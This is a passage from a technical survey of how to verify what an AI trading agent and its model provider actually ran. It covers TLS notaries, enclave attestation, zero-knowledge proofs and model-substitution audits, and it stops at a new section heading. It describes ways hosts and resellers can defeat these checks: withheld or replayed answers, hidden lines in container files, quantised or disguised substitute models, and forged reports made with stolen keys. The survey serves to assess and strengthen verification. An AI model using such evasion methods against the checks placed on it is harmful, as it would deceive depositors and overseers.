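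| Mistral 3B | 0.753 | 0.756 (1.00×) | 1.33 (1.77×) | 5.94 (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.901 | 1.06 (1.18×) | 1.59 (1.77×) | 6.03 (6.70×) |

At the 32nd message, the notary adds between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds whichever model answers. The added time is therefore a better guide to the overhead than the ratio, which is highest for the fastest models. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as "typically under 3×", which holds for the first message. By the 32nd, four of the five models exceed 3×, and Mistral 3B takes almost eight times as long as a direct call.

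These ratios are somewhat too high for long conversations. Grigor and colleagues timed the direct call with a single short message and extrapolated from it, but a real 32nd message would include the conversation so far and take longer even without a notary. However, the times for the first message seem to leave out the initial setup. Elsewhere, Grigor and colleagues report 2.93 seconds for a single notarised call to Mistral 8B, about three times as long as the direct call.

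The delay grows because the API keeps no memory between calls, so the agent sends the entire conversation every time. The protocol requires far more upload for data sent than for data received. TLSNotary estimates that an upgrade planned for 2025 would need about 25 megabytes of upload per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 0.04 megabytes for each kilobyte received. The 32nd request contains roughly 47 kilobytes, so sending it would require almost 500 megabytes of upload. The test machines could upload that in under a second, but a home connection with an upload speed of 50 megabits per second would take about 80 seconds.

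An agent can keep its requests short by replacing old messages with a summary, as Grigor and colleagues suggest. The trace must also include the summary, or the host could substitute a false one.

#### A notary inside an enclave

Grigor and colleagues also ran the notary in an Intel TDX enclave, so that its operator can't easily make it sign a false session. This increased the time for a 32-message conversation by 12%, from 136.1 to 152.0 seconds. The extra time is worthwhile for depositors. Someone who breaks the enclave can forge sessions but can't read the prompts, because the notary never had them in plain text, whereas someone who breaks an enclave proxy can do both.

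### VeriTrade

VeriTrade uses both methods. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an enclave proxy, which is enough because this data is public. Its prompts go through a notary because they contain the access key and possibly a proprietary strategy. The host bundles the proofs and submits them with each trading decision, and anyone can check them on a web page.

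Over 20 runs for each method, a decision took 5.80 seconds with the notary and 4.20 seconds with an enclave proxy instead. The extra 1.6 seconds makes no difference to an agent that trades periodically, but it would rule out high-frequency trading.

VeriTrade's main code runs on the host's ordinary server, so the host presumably controls the wallet too. If so, the proofs let depositors detect a trade that the agent didn't choose, but only after the host has made it. As with a shim, only a wallet that requires a valid proof would prevent such trades.

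### Old proofs and withheld answers

VET does not yet protect against replays, but both remedies that Grigor and colleagues suggest, timestamps and public random values, would work with Web Proofs. The notary has the time of each session and could sign it. The AID could also require every prompt to include a recent random value, so an old trace would contain the wrong value.

Withheld answers are harder to deal with, because Web Proofs don't stop the host from running the agent repeatedly and submitting only the answer he likes. VeriTrade takes 5.8 seconds per decision, so the host could run it 20 times in about two minutes.

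A notary could number each client's sessions, as a shim could number its answers, so that a withheld session would leave a gap. But the host could get around this by opening sessions under a second name. In the MPC version, the notary also can't distinguish a call to Claude from any other call, so a gap might only mean that the host left out an unrelated call.

### Whether the service runs the model it names

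A Web Proof identifies the server that answered. The model's name in the response is just text from that server, and VET assumes it is true. That assumption is easier to accept for a company's own API than for a reseller's. In the tests above, the calls to GPT-4o went through an endpoint run by another company, RedPill, so a Web Proof of such a call would identify RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

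There is evidence that some resellers deliver a different model from the one they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers, and tested three in detail. They sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints (each a model at one reseller) and compared the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (about 46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%.

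In a controlled test with known models, this fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so it is unlikely that all eleven mismatches were errors. But in four of them, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which cost-cutting doesn't explain. The three resellers are also a small sample of an unofficial market, so they are weak evidence about established companies.

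#### Why subtle substitutions escape text tests

A dishonest provider could serve a *quantised* version of the requested model, which stores its weights as less precise numbers and costs less to run. This would be harder to detect than replacing GPT-5 with a tiny model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmarks didn't help much either. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% in full precision and 77.84% in 8-bit form.

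The provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, a statistical comparison of the texts did no better than chance at detecting the substitution. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and use the real model only for those.

Cai and colleagues got a much clearer signal from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word fragment in its output. But the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to supply the log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic's API didn't offer them, and OpenAI's gave them only for the 20 most likely fragments.

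#### API-TAIL

Newer methods detect partial substitution better, even from text alone. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that honest providers also change a model's output when they set a different temperature (which controls randomness), penalise repetition or add a hidden instruction. These changes shift all answers together, whereas an occasional substitute model produces a few answers that stand out.

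The tester runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer. For an answer of *L* word fragments, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over the fragments *t* = 1, …, *L*,

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at fragment *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise that the model would expect there, and σₜ² is its variance. If the expected total is 120, the actual total 150 and the standard deviation 8, then *z* = 3.75. The tester picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which absorbs most of the honest differences. She then counts the answers with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. In one test the limit was seven out of 200. She sets it beforehand by running her own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

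Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. When a substitute model answered one in ten of 200 requests, they caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was below 7% at all 26 providers they classed as honest. They based that classification on the providers' own information and a short test, so some of the 26 may not have been honest. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

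The method did poorly against the closest substitute, the previous release of Qwen. In one setting it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. Providers that used very coarse 4-bit weights also passed nearly every test that used short answers. The tester needs the model's weights, so she can't use the method on Claude or GPT.

#### Closed models and deliberate disguise

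For closed models, auditors compare a reseller's answers with those of the official API. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ more than on common facts. Its method detected all 155 substitutions in a test with 16 endpoints and gave no false positives in 16 controls. In simulations where the substitute answered 15% of requests, it detected 95% of cases. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also aim to estimate the share of diverted requests and identify the substitute.

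A provider who knows about such tests can train a model to pass them. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned weak models at low cost to imitate the fingerprints of stronger ones, and the weak models consistently passed representative tests. They also proved that a tester with a limited number of questions and an imperfect classifier can be fooled this way.

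Web Proofs can make these audits more useful because a notary's signature would refute a reseller's claim that the auditor invented the answers. The reseller also can't easily reserve the real model for notarised sessions, since in the MPC version those sessions look like any other connection, except possibly in their timing.

None of this lets a depositor check Anthropic itself. She can find out whether a reseller's Claude behaves like Anthropic's, or whether today's Claude behaves like last month's, but she has no independent copy of Claude to compare Anthropic's with. Anthropic would have to run the model in an enclave and attest the weights, which Cai and colleagues consider the most robust solution. In their test with Llama 3 8B on an H100, the enclave reduced throughput by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. They think the main obstacle is persuading providers to offer enclaves.

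## Zero-knowledge proofs about an attestation

If a model company ran its model in an enclave, every customer could get a signed report. But some verifiers don't have the resources to check a report, and some hosts don't want to show theirs in full. A zero-knowledge proof about the report can help with both problems. It proves only the statement "I hold a valid attestation report with these properties", not the model's arithmetic. Checking a report takes a few signature checks and comparisons, so it is a far smaller computation to prove than the one that produces a language model's answer.

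The proof has to be short so that checking it takes little computation. It also has to reveal nothing beyond the statement it proves, so that parts of the report can stay secret.

### Checking a report on a blockchain

Suppose the fund keeps its money in a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and the contract should release money only to the attested agent. A laptop can check a report in milliseconds, but checking it in the contract is expensive because every computer that maintains the blockchain repeats the work, and users pay for each operation in units called *gas*. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post on Flashbots' forum, explains that Ethereum had no built-in check for the type of signature in Intel's reports, and that reading the certificates also costs a lot of gas.

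The post moves the check to an ordinary computer with a *zkVM*, a proof system that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly:

1. The prover downloads Intel's signed data on patch levels and gives it to the program together with the report.
2. Inside the zkVM, the program checks the signatures and certificates on Intel's data and on the report, then the patch level.
3. The zkVM produces a STARK, a type of proof that is expensive to check on a blockchain. The prover converts it into a Groth16 proof, which is cheap to check and always costs the same.
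4. The contract checks the Groth16 proof against the program's public output and an identifier for the program.

The identifier shows which program ran, as the measurement does for an enclave. Without it, the host could submit a valid proof for a different program that accepts every report. The program also needs today's date to reject expired certificates, but a zkVM has no clock. If the prover supplies the date, the contract should compare it with its own.

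#### Gas and proving times

According to the forum post, the last step uses about 250,000 gas. Three other projects have published figures. Marlin's *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* gives timings for an early verifier that checks only the signature format used by Amazon's Nitro reports. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation* (2024) describes a public contract for Intel reports. Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification*, which covers Nitro reports, has the most recent prices, from January 2026.

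| Source | Gas for a direct check | Gas with a proof | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots forum post | Not given | 250,000 | 8 hours on a 64-core server |
| Marlin | Not given | Not given | 2.5 hours on 8 cores; 5.5 minutes with an H100 |
| Automata Network | 4 million | 300,000 | 2–5 minutes on a proving service |
| Espresso | 63 million | 260,000–270,000 | Not given |

Graphics processors account for much of the difference in time. Marlin's time fell from 2.5 hours to 2.5 minutes with an H100, and the conversion to Groth16 raised the total to 5.5 minutes.

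Espresso's cost per report fell from about $93 to $0.53, including $0.13 to the network that produces the proof. (The $93 comes from rounding; Espresso's own prices give about $103.) At the same prices, checking an Intel report directly would cost about $6.50, and checking it with a proof would cost about $0.50 plus the proving fee. An agent that restarts once a month could pay the $6.50 and avoid waiting for a proof. The saving matters more when gas is expensive or a contract deals with many agents. Espresso found direct checks infeasible on some blockchains built on top of Ethereum after an Ethereum upgrade changed gas costs, so proofs were necessary there.

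A contract can also save gas without a zero-knowledge proof by storing the results of earlier checks. Espresso's figure of 63 million gas applies when the contract has not verified any of the certificates before. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a contract that stores attestation keys from earlier reports so that it can check later reports signed with the same key faster.

#### Where short proofs are enough

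These on-chain systems don't need secrecy. According to Automata Network's documentation, the program's public output includes the whole body of the report, so anyone can read the measurement. The contract needs the measurement to identify the program, because a genuine report can describe any program. OpenZeppelin's contract compares the measurement with an approved list only if that option is turned on. Otherwise, a valid report from a malicious agent would pass.

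Blockchain developers often call such proofs "zero-knowledge" anyway. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that many of them are only *succinct*, meaning short and quick to check. The label could mislead a developer who relies on one of these proofs to hide an agent's measurement.

Short proofs can also replace trust in an attestation service. Many users let a cloud company's service check reports because they lack the expertise or don't want to follow every firmware update. *Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Lu and Sun, two researchers at TikTok, proposes that the service prove it followed the checking procedure. A consortium audits the procedure and the approved values, and users receive a key for verifying the proofs. Lu and Sun built a prototype. Users still have to trust the consortium's audit, and new approved values presumably require new keys.

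### The TEE_HEE container file

TEE_HEE's makers did need secrecy, because of the API keys in the agent's container file. Phala describes a short program for a zkVM that reads the secret file and makes two comparisons. It uses these values:

| Value | Public or private |
|---|---|
| *L*: the line "image: teeheehee/err_err_ttyl@sha256:50c3f8a0…5116eb7" | Public |
| *a*, *b*: where this line starts and ends in the file | Public |
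| *k*: the file's length | Public |
| *h*: the hash 70ec07c3…93fe2c4b | Public |
| *F*: the complete file | Private |

Cryptographers call the private value the *witness*. The prover shows that he knows a file *F* of length *k* for which

*F*[*a*…*b*] = *L* and SHA-256(*F*) = *h*.

A depositor learns the image line, its position and the file's length. The rest of the file, including the API keys and startup arguments, stays hidden. The hash *h* ties the proof to the hardware because it is also the container-file entry in the agent's event log. After replaying the log and matching it to the signed report, the depositor knows that the enclave loaded *F*. The host can't substitute an invented file with the right image line because he would have to find a second file with the same hash.

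She also has to check the program's output. In the code Phala published, a failed comparison ends the program early without an error, so a proof of a failed run should verify too, but only a successful run outputs a zero byte.

#### What the hidden lines could contain

The proof covers one line of the file, and the rest of the file can change what that line means. The comparison starts at the word "image", so it would miss a "#" just before it. Docker would then treat the line as a comment and could run a different image named elsewhere in the file. The file could also start a second container next to the agent, give the expected image a startup argument that changes its behaviour, or use an environment variable to redirect the agent's questions.

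Nothing suggests that TEE_HEE's makers did any of this. Phala printed a few more lines of the file, but the proof doesn't cover them.

A better statement would reveal everything except the keys. The makers could publish the file with gaps in place of the keys, and prove that filling each gap with some string of letters and digits gives a file with the hash *h*. This should take little extra computation, because the program already hashes the entire file.

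Even a perfect proof wouldn't protect a weak password in the file, because anyone who knows the rest of the file could check guesses against the public hash. Long random API keys are safe from this attack.

Phala expected later versions of dstack to handle secrets differently, so that plain hashing would be enough. Dstack now keeps the secret values out of the measured file. This is the better solution where it's available, because the developer can publish the whole file for anyone to read.

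### Hiding the image or the machine

A developer may want to keep even the image line secret. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft internet standard, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) list what a report reveals. An attacker can use firmware versions to work out which known flaws to try, and the hash of customised software can identify the same system wherever it appears. They suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to limit what the final recipient learns, but add that somebody still has to examine the full evidence.

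For the trading agent, the developer could prove that its image is on a list of approved ones without revealing which. The public values would be the chip maker's root key, a minimum patch level *p*, the report's data field *d*, and the root hash *ρ* of a Merkle tree that contains the approved measurements. The private witness would be the report *R*, its signature and certificates, and the path through the tree. The prover would show that

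- the signature on *R* is valid and its certificates lead to the root key,
- *R* contains *d* and a patch level of at least *p*, and
- the measurement in *R* is in the tree with root *ρ*.

For a list of 1,000 images, the path has about ten hashes.

#### Who has built it

The idea is older than today's enclaves. Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, designed a protocol for TPMs, the security chips on motherboards. The host and the verifier first agree on a list of acceptable configurations *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. The TPM then hides the machine's actual configuration *c* in a commitment,

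*C* = *g*^*c* · *h*^*r* mod *P*,

where *g*, *h* and *P* are public numbers (this *h* is not the file hash above) and *r* is a random secret that the TPM shares with the host. It signs *C* together with the verifier's random number. For each configuration on the list, both sides compute

*y*ⱼ = *C* / *g*^*c*ⱼ mod *P*.

If *c* equals *c*ⱼ, the powers of *g* cancel and *y*ⱼ = *h*^*r*. The host knows *r*, which is the private key for this *y*ⱼ. The host then makes a *ring signature*, which shows that the signer holds one of the *n* private keys without revealing which. The signature gets longer as the list grows. TPMs would also have needed new firmware to sign such a commitment.

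*Towards a Privacy-preserving Attestation for Virtualized Networks* (Arfaoui, Jacques and colleagues) avoids the firmware change. The TPM signs an ordinary quote, and the host's hypervisor proves that it has a valid quote for a configuration on the list. The researchers implemented this for mobile networks, where several customers share a machine, and report that it is fast enough for practical use. The proof hides the configuration, but the chip's public key is visible and still identifies the machine. The proof also offers little privacy if the list is short, since a customer can guess the right one of four configurations a quarter of the time.

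Their security proof is weaker than an agent's depositor would want. They aim to stop even a malicious hypervisor from convincing a customer that her VM runs on a machine where it doesn't, but the formal definition assumes that hypervisors are always honest.

Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) describes a demonstration with USB security keys. The browser proves that a key on the website's list signed a message, without revealing which key it was or the make or model of the device. Producing the proof took a few seconds, and checking it took a few hundred milliseconds. The demonstration worked with existing devices, but Cloudflare had not put it into production.

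According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), Intel's older EPID scheme similarly used zero-knowledge proofs to keep attestation of Intel enclaves anonymous, but verifiers had to go through Intel's online service. Intel has deprecated EPID in favour of a scheme that data centres can run themselves.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest the zero-knowledge proof that would suit the trading agent best. The prover would show that the enclave's report and the TPM's quote match, and that the TPM's certificates belong to an approved cloud provider, without publishing the certificates. They haven't built it, and they expect the main difficulty to be persuading cloud companies to publish the necessary lists.

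Hiding the image also prevents the depositor from reading the code of the particular version she is dealing with, so she depends on every version on the list being safe. If version 3 of the agent has a serious bug but stays on the list, a dishonest host can choose to run it, and his proof will look the same as everyone else's.

### Stolen keys and faulty proofs

A report forged with a stolen hardware key has a valid signature, so a proof about it is valid too. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated a forged report against Automata Network's on-chain verification on a test network. A zkVM check applies the same rules as a direct check, so it would also accept the forgery.

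Hiding the machine's identity makes it harder to limit the damage from a stolen key. A verifier who sees the certificate can look up the machine in an operator's registry or reject a revoked key. If the proof hides the certificate, the prover has to include both checks in the statement and use current lists. Otherwise a hundred agents could rely on one stolen key, and outsiders could not connect them.

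The proof system can also fail. According to Automata Network's documentation, when developers find a security flaw in a version of a proof system, Automata's verifier freezes that version and rejects its proofs. Until someone finds the flaw, a host might get a false proof accepted without attacking the chip. The contract therefore depends on the hardware, the checking program and the proof system, and a serious flaw in any of them can make it accept a false claim.

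Secrecy also depends on who produces the proof, because the prover sees everything the proof is supposed to hide. A developer with a secret report or container file therefore has to produce the proof on his own hardware, and a full check of a report may take hours without a graphics processor. Espresso sends its reports to an outside proving network, which it lists among the parties it has to trust. If a report is public, a dishonest prover could cause delays but couldn't forge a result as long as the proof system is sound.

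### Linking the proof to the running agent

The host can prove a statement about a container file with only the file and no enclave, and the proof remains valid after he switches the agent off. The event log and the signed report show that an enclave loaded this file at some point, but not that the same enclave wrote the answer on the depositor's screen.

To show that the report is current, the statement being proved has to include something from a live report, such as the hash of the question and answer that Jin and colleagues use, with a fresh random number added. If the host keeps the report private, the proof must make this hash public so that the depositor can compare it with her own. Otherwise the host could keep using an old report, since he would still hold a valid one.

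A smart contract can't easily send a random number and wait for the reply. It can instead require the report to include the hash of a recent block, which nobody could have known before that block existed.

Generating a new proof for every answer would take minutes each time, which is too slow for many trades. The agent could instead create a key pair in the enclave when it starts and put a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The host proves once that the report is valid, and the contract registers the key. After that, the agent signs each order and the contract checks only the signature. Espresso likewise requests a new proof only when the code changes or the program restarts.

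But a registered key stays registered even if the chip maker revokes the hardware key the next day, so the contract should let registrations expire. Renewing a registration daily with a new proof would cost about $16 a month at Espresso's January prices.

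## Zero-knowledge proofs of the agent's computation

To prove the computation itself, the host publishes a commitment to the model's weights once, then sends with each answer a proof that these weights and the depositor's prompt produce that answer. Unlike a proof about an attestation report, this proof doesn't depend on a chip.

A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and the host has to express them all as arithmetic in a *finite field*. In the simplest case, this means arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, where each result is replaced by its remainder on division by *p*.

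### A small matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying its weights by lists of numbers that represent the text. These multiplications suit the *sumcheck* protocol, which checks a very long sum in a few short rounds of random questions (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

Suppose *p* = 101, the input is *x* = (2, 3), and the weight matrix *W* has the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct output is

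*y* = *xW* = (2·1 + 3·5, 2·4 + 3·2) = (17, 14).

The host can prove this as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, the host publishes a commitment to the four weights.
2. The host claims that the output is (17, 14).
3. The depositor's program picks a random number, say 5, and mixes the two outputs into one: (1 − 5)·17 + 5·14 = 2. Mixing the two columns of *W* in the same way gives 16 for the first row and −10 for the second. If the claim is true, 2·16 + 3·(−10) must also equal 2.
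4. The host sends a polynomial that describes this sum, *g*(*t*) = 32 − 36*t* − 26*t*². Its value at 0 is the first term, 32, and its value at 1 is the second, −30. The program checks that they add up to 2.
5. The program picks another random number, say 3, and calculates *g*(3) = −310, which is 94 modulo 101.
6. The program mixes the input with the same number: (1 − 3)·2 + 3·3 = 5. The host then opens the commitment, which means he proves that the corresponding mixture of the four committed weights is 39. Since 5·39 = 195, which is also 94 modulo 101, the program accepts.

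If the host claims (17, 15) instead, the true polynomial has the wrong sum, so he has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points. He therefore avoids detection only if the second random number is one of those points, or if the first happened to hide the difference. The chance of this is at most 3 in 101. Real systems use much larger fields; *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the random numbers for these rounds from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

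A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only *n* rounds, so the depositor's program never has to repeat the multiplication. The two sides don't need to exchange messages either, because the host can derive each random number by hashing everything he has sent so far. He can't know the number before he has committed to his claim.

In this example, the host reveals a little about the weights, because the polynomial and the number 39 depend on them. A zero-knowledge version masks both.

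### Rounding and softmax

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, and on a GPU the result can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests in a batch. A tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it. Solberg therefore converts the model to use only integers, with an exact rule for every rounding step.

Suppose the model has to divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number. The host gives the result, 63, and a remainder, 3. The verifier checks that

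1,003 + 8 = 16·63 + 3

and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. (Adding 8 makes the division round to the nearest number instead of always down.) Without the second check, the host could give 62 with a remainder of 19.

Arithmetic modulo a prime gives the prover another way to cheat, because different integers can be equal modulo the prime, as 17 and 118 are modulo 101. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every intermediate result, so that any statement that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary integers.

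Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into positive weights that add up to one, uses exponentials. These are expensive to express as field arithmetic, so provers put the values in a table beforehand. Sable's table for attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) has 2²³ entries of the form

*T*(*x*) = 2¹⁰·*e*^(−*cx*), rounded to a whole number,

where *x* is the gap between a score and the highest score, and *c* is a constant. The host shows that each pair of *x* and *T*(*x*) in the computation is in the table.

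To do this for all the pairs at once, he encodes them as field elements *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and proves, at a random point *Z*, that

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*),

where the second sum runs over the entries *v* of the table and *m*(*v*) counts how often each occurs. An entry that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match. But if the host used the same false entry *p* times, the fractions would add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero modulo *p*. One sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 720 billion lookups, far more than *p*, so Sable splits them into 726 groups that are each smaller than *p*.

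### What follows from a valid proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows the depositor that this output follows from the committed weights and this input, even if the host owns the server, has attached an interposer to its memory or has stolen an Intel key. An auditor can check the same proof a year later.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show a user where the model ran, since any computer with the weights can produce the proof. It also doesn't show who saw her data. The proof can hide the weights from her, but it doesn't hide her question from the host that produces it. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that addresses both problems for open models. With it, a client needs 179 megabytes of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally. But *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026), a survey of confidential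 inference, found no design that keeps the whole pipeline confidential from query to answer.

The proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are the advertised ones. A host can commit to a cheaper model and produce valid proofs for it. If the model is open, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights, and Solberg warns that the verifier must never accept the commitment from the server. If the model is closed, the depositor can establish only that the weights haven't changed since an earlier check. The root hash in Tinfoil's Modelwrap has the same limitation.

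A correct commitment may still be to a slightly different model, because the host has to convert the weights to integers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That loss is modest, but customers have to accept the integer version as the product because the proof doesn't cover the original.

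### zkAgent

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the host proved every token separately, a transcript of a few hundred tokens would need hundreds of proofs, each covering much of the same text.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, prove the whole transcript at once. They use the *causal mask*, a rule in these models that lets the calculation for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the finished transcript goes through the model in a single pass, the model therefore makes the same prediction at each position as it did when it was writing. The proof has these parts:

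1. It covers the steps that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, which earlier systems for language models left out.
2. It covers one pass of the model over the entire transcript.
3. It shows that each token the model wrote is the one that this pass selects at that position.
4. For each tool result, it includes a smaller proof of where the result came from. A website's answer needs a zkTLS proof, which is similar to the Web Proofs in VET, and a program that the provider runs itself needs a zkVM proof.

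If the price feed returned $40, the transcript includes that text, but the model didn't generate it. The smaller proof ties the text to the price feed, and the pass then shows that the model wrote "sell 200" after reading it.

The single pass works only if the integer conversion treats each token as it did during the live run. If the rounding scale depended on the text, later tokens could change how the model rounds earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore derive the scale from the weights alone. Their method also works for every possible input, so an honest host can always produce a proof. Sable doesn't guarantee this, because an extreme input could push a value out of range, though none of the 3.45 million tokens of real text in Solberg's tests did.

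#### The published results

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, with a 512-token transcript. Proving took 0.40 seconds per token, and checking the complete proof took 0.42 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, the test ran on a server with an Intel Xeon 6982P-C processor, and a later version of the paper gives about 0.30 seconds per token.

Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent proves 767 times faster than zkGPT and that verification takes 0.42 seconds instead of 4,361. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had reported in *zkGPT* that their system achieved speedups of 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems.

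Most of the 767-fold speedup probably comes from proving the transcript once instead of token by token. zkGPT needs 21.8 seconds for one pass of GPT-2, which Xia and colleagues estimate is about 0.68 seconds per input token, though they had to infer the input's length. By that measure, zkAgent is roughly twice as fast, but it ran on a newer processor. The 767-fold speedup is real for anyone who needs to prove a long transcript, but it doesn't mean that the underlying arithmetic became hundreds of times faster.

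In the most agent-like test, a real coding-assistant run, zkAgent took 99.74 seconds to produce the complete proof and 0.28 seconds to verify it. The paper's abstract names only one model, GPT-2. If the run used GPT-2 on the same server, 99.74 seconds would cover proofs for about 250 tokens at 0.40 seconds each, or about 330 at the later rate, not counting any time for the tools. That is a short run for a coding assistant, which may read several files before writing any code.

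Wang and colleagues conclude that verifiable agent execution is practical. The short verification time supports this conclusion, but the test used GPT-2, which is far too weak to run a useful agent. The test is therefore better evidence that the parts of such a proof work together than that the proof is practical. The paper is a preprint, which Wang and colleagues list as under review at USENIX Security.

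### The fastest provers

The table compares zkAgent with other provers on similar models. Xia and colleagues collected the figures for the first three systems and for Attestable. They caution that the figures come from different hardware and security settings, so only large differences between systems in the same group mean much.

| Group | System | Hardware | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | zkGPT | Xeon 6126 | 0.68 s |
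| GPT-2 | zkAgent | Xeon 6982P-C | 0.30–0.40 s |
| GPT-2 | DeepProve | EPYC 9254 or Ryzen 9 | 0.34–0.47 s |
| Models with about 30 billion parameters | Sable, with Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s |
| Models with about 30 billion parameters | Attestable, with Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s |

DeepProve also proves a whole generated sequence at once, and it is about as fast as zkAgent. Neither has a clear lead on GPT-2.

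Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as Solberg's own software needs to compute them. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, so it suits only open models. Attestable's proofs are much smaller, at 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes. But those figures come from the company, which launched in August 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels the figures alpha results. Sable's code is public, so its speed is easier to confirm.

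#### FlashProve

The largest model in these tests is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare used it to test FlashProve, a zero-knowledge prover that Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

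An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's report. FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

But FlashProve's speed figure counts the tokens that the model reads. Solberg points out that, by default, a proof checks only one output token, the model's first choice after a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system, but the distinction matters for agents because a proof of the word "sell" doesn't cover the reasoning before it or the number after it. A 4,096-token Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule that ended it.

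Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast verifier has agreed with the Lean verifier in every test so far. This is good evidence that the two verifiers match, but it doesn't rule out a bug that only an attacker would trigger.

### Does the technique still stop at GPT-2?

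In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues judged that proofs of inference were feasible only for models in GPT-2's class, and built VET around other methods. That limit was already debatable, because zkLLM had proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a GPU. A month before VET, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented ZK-DeepSeek, which it describes as a provable large-scale language model.

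Grigor and colleagues were closer to the truth about complete replies. *TopLoc* (2025), a paper on cheaper statistical checks, estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. That is about 16 minutes per token, apparently assuming a separate proof for each token. In early 2026, zkAgent could prove whole transcripts, but its main results were still for GPT-2.

By November 2026 the judgement was out of date, since Sable had proved complete sequences from a model with about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2. But the agents that VET was designed for don't benefit yet, because they call closed models through an API, and only the company with the weights can produce the proof. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. VeriTrade's developers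 would therefore have to replace Claude with an open model or keep using a notary.

### Sampling, long transcripts and tools

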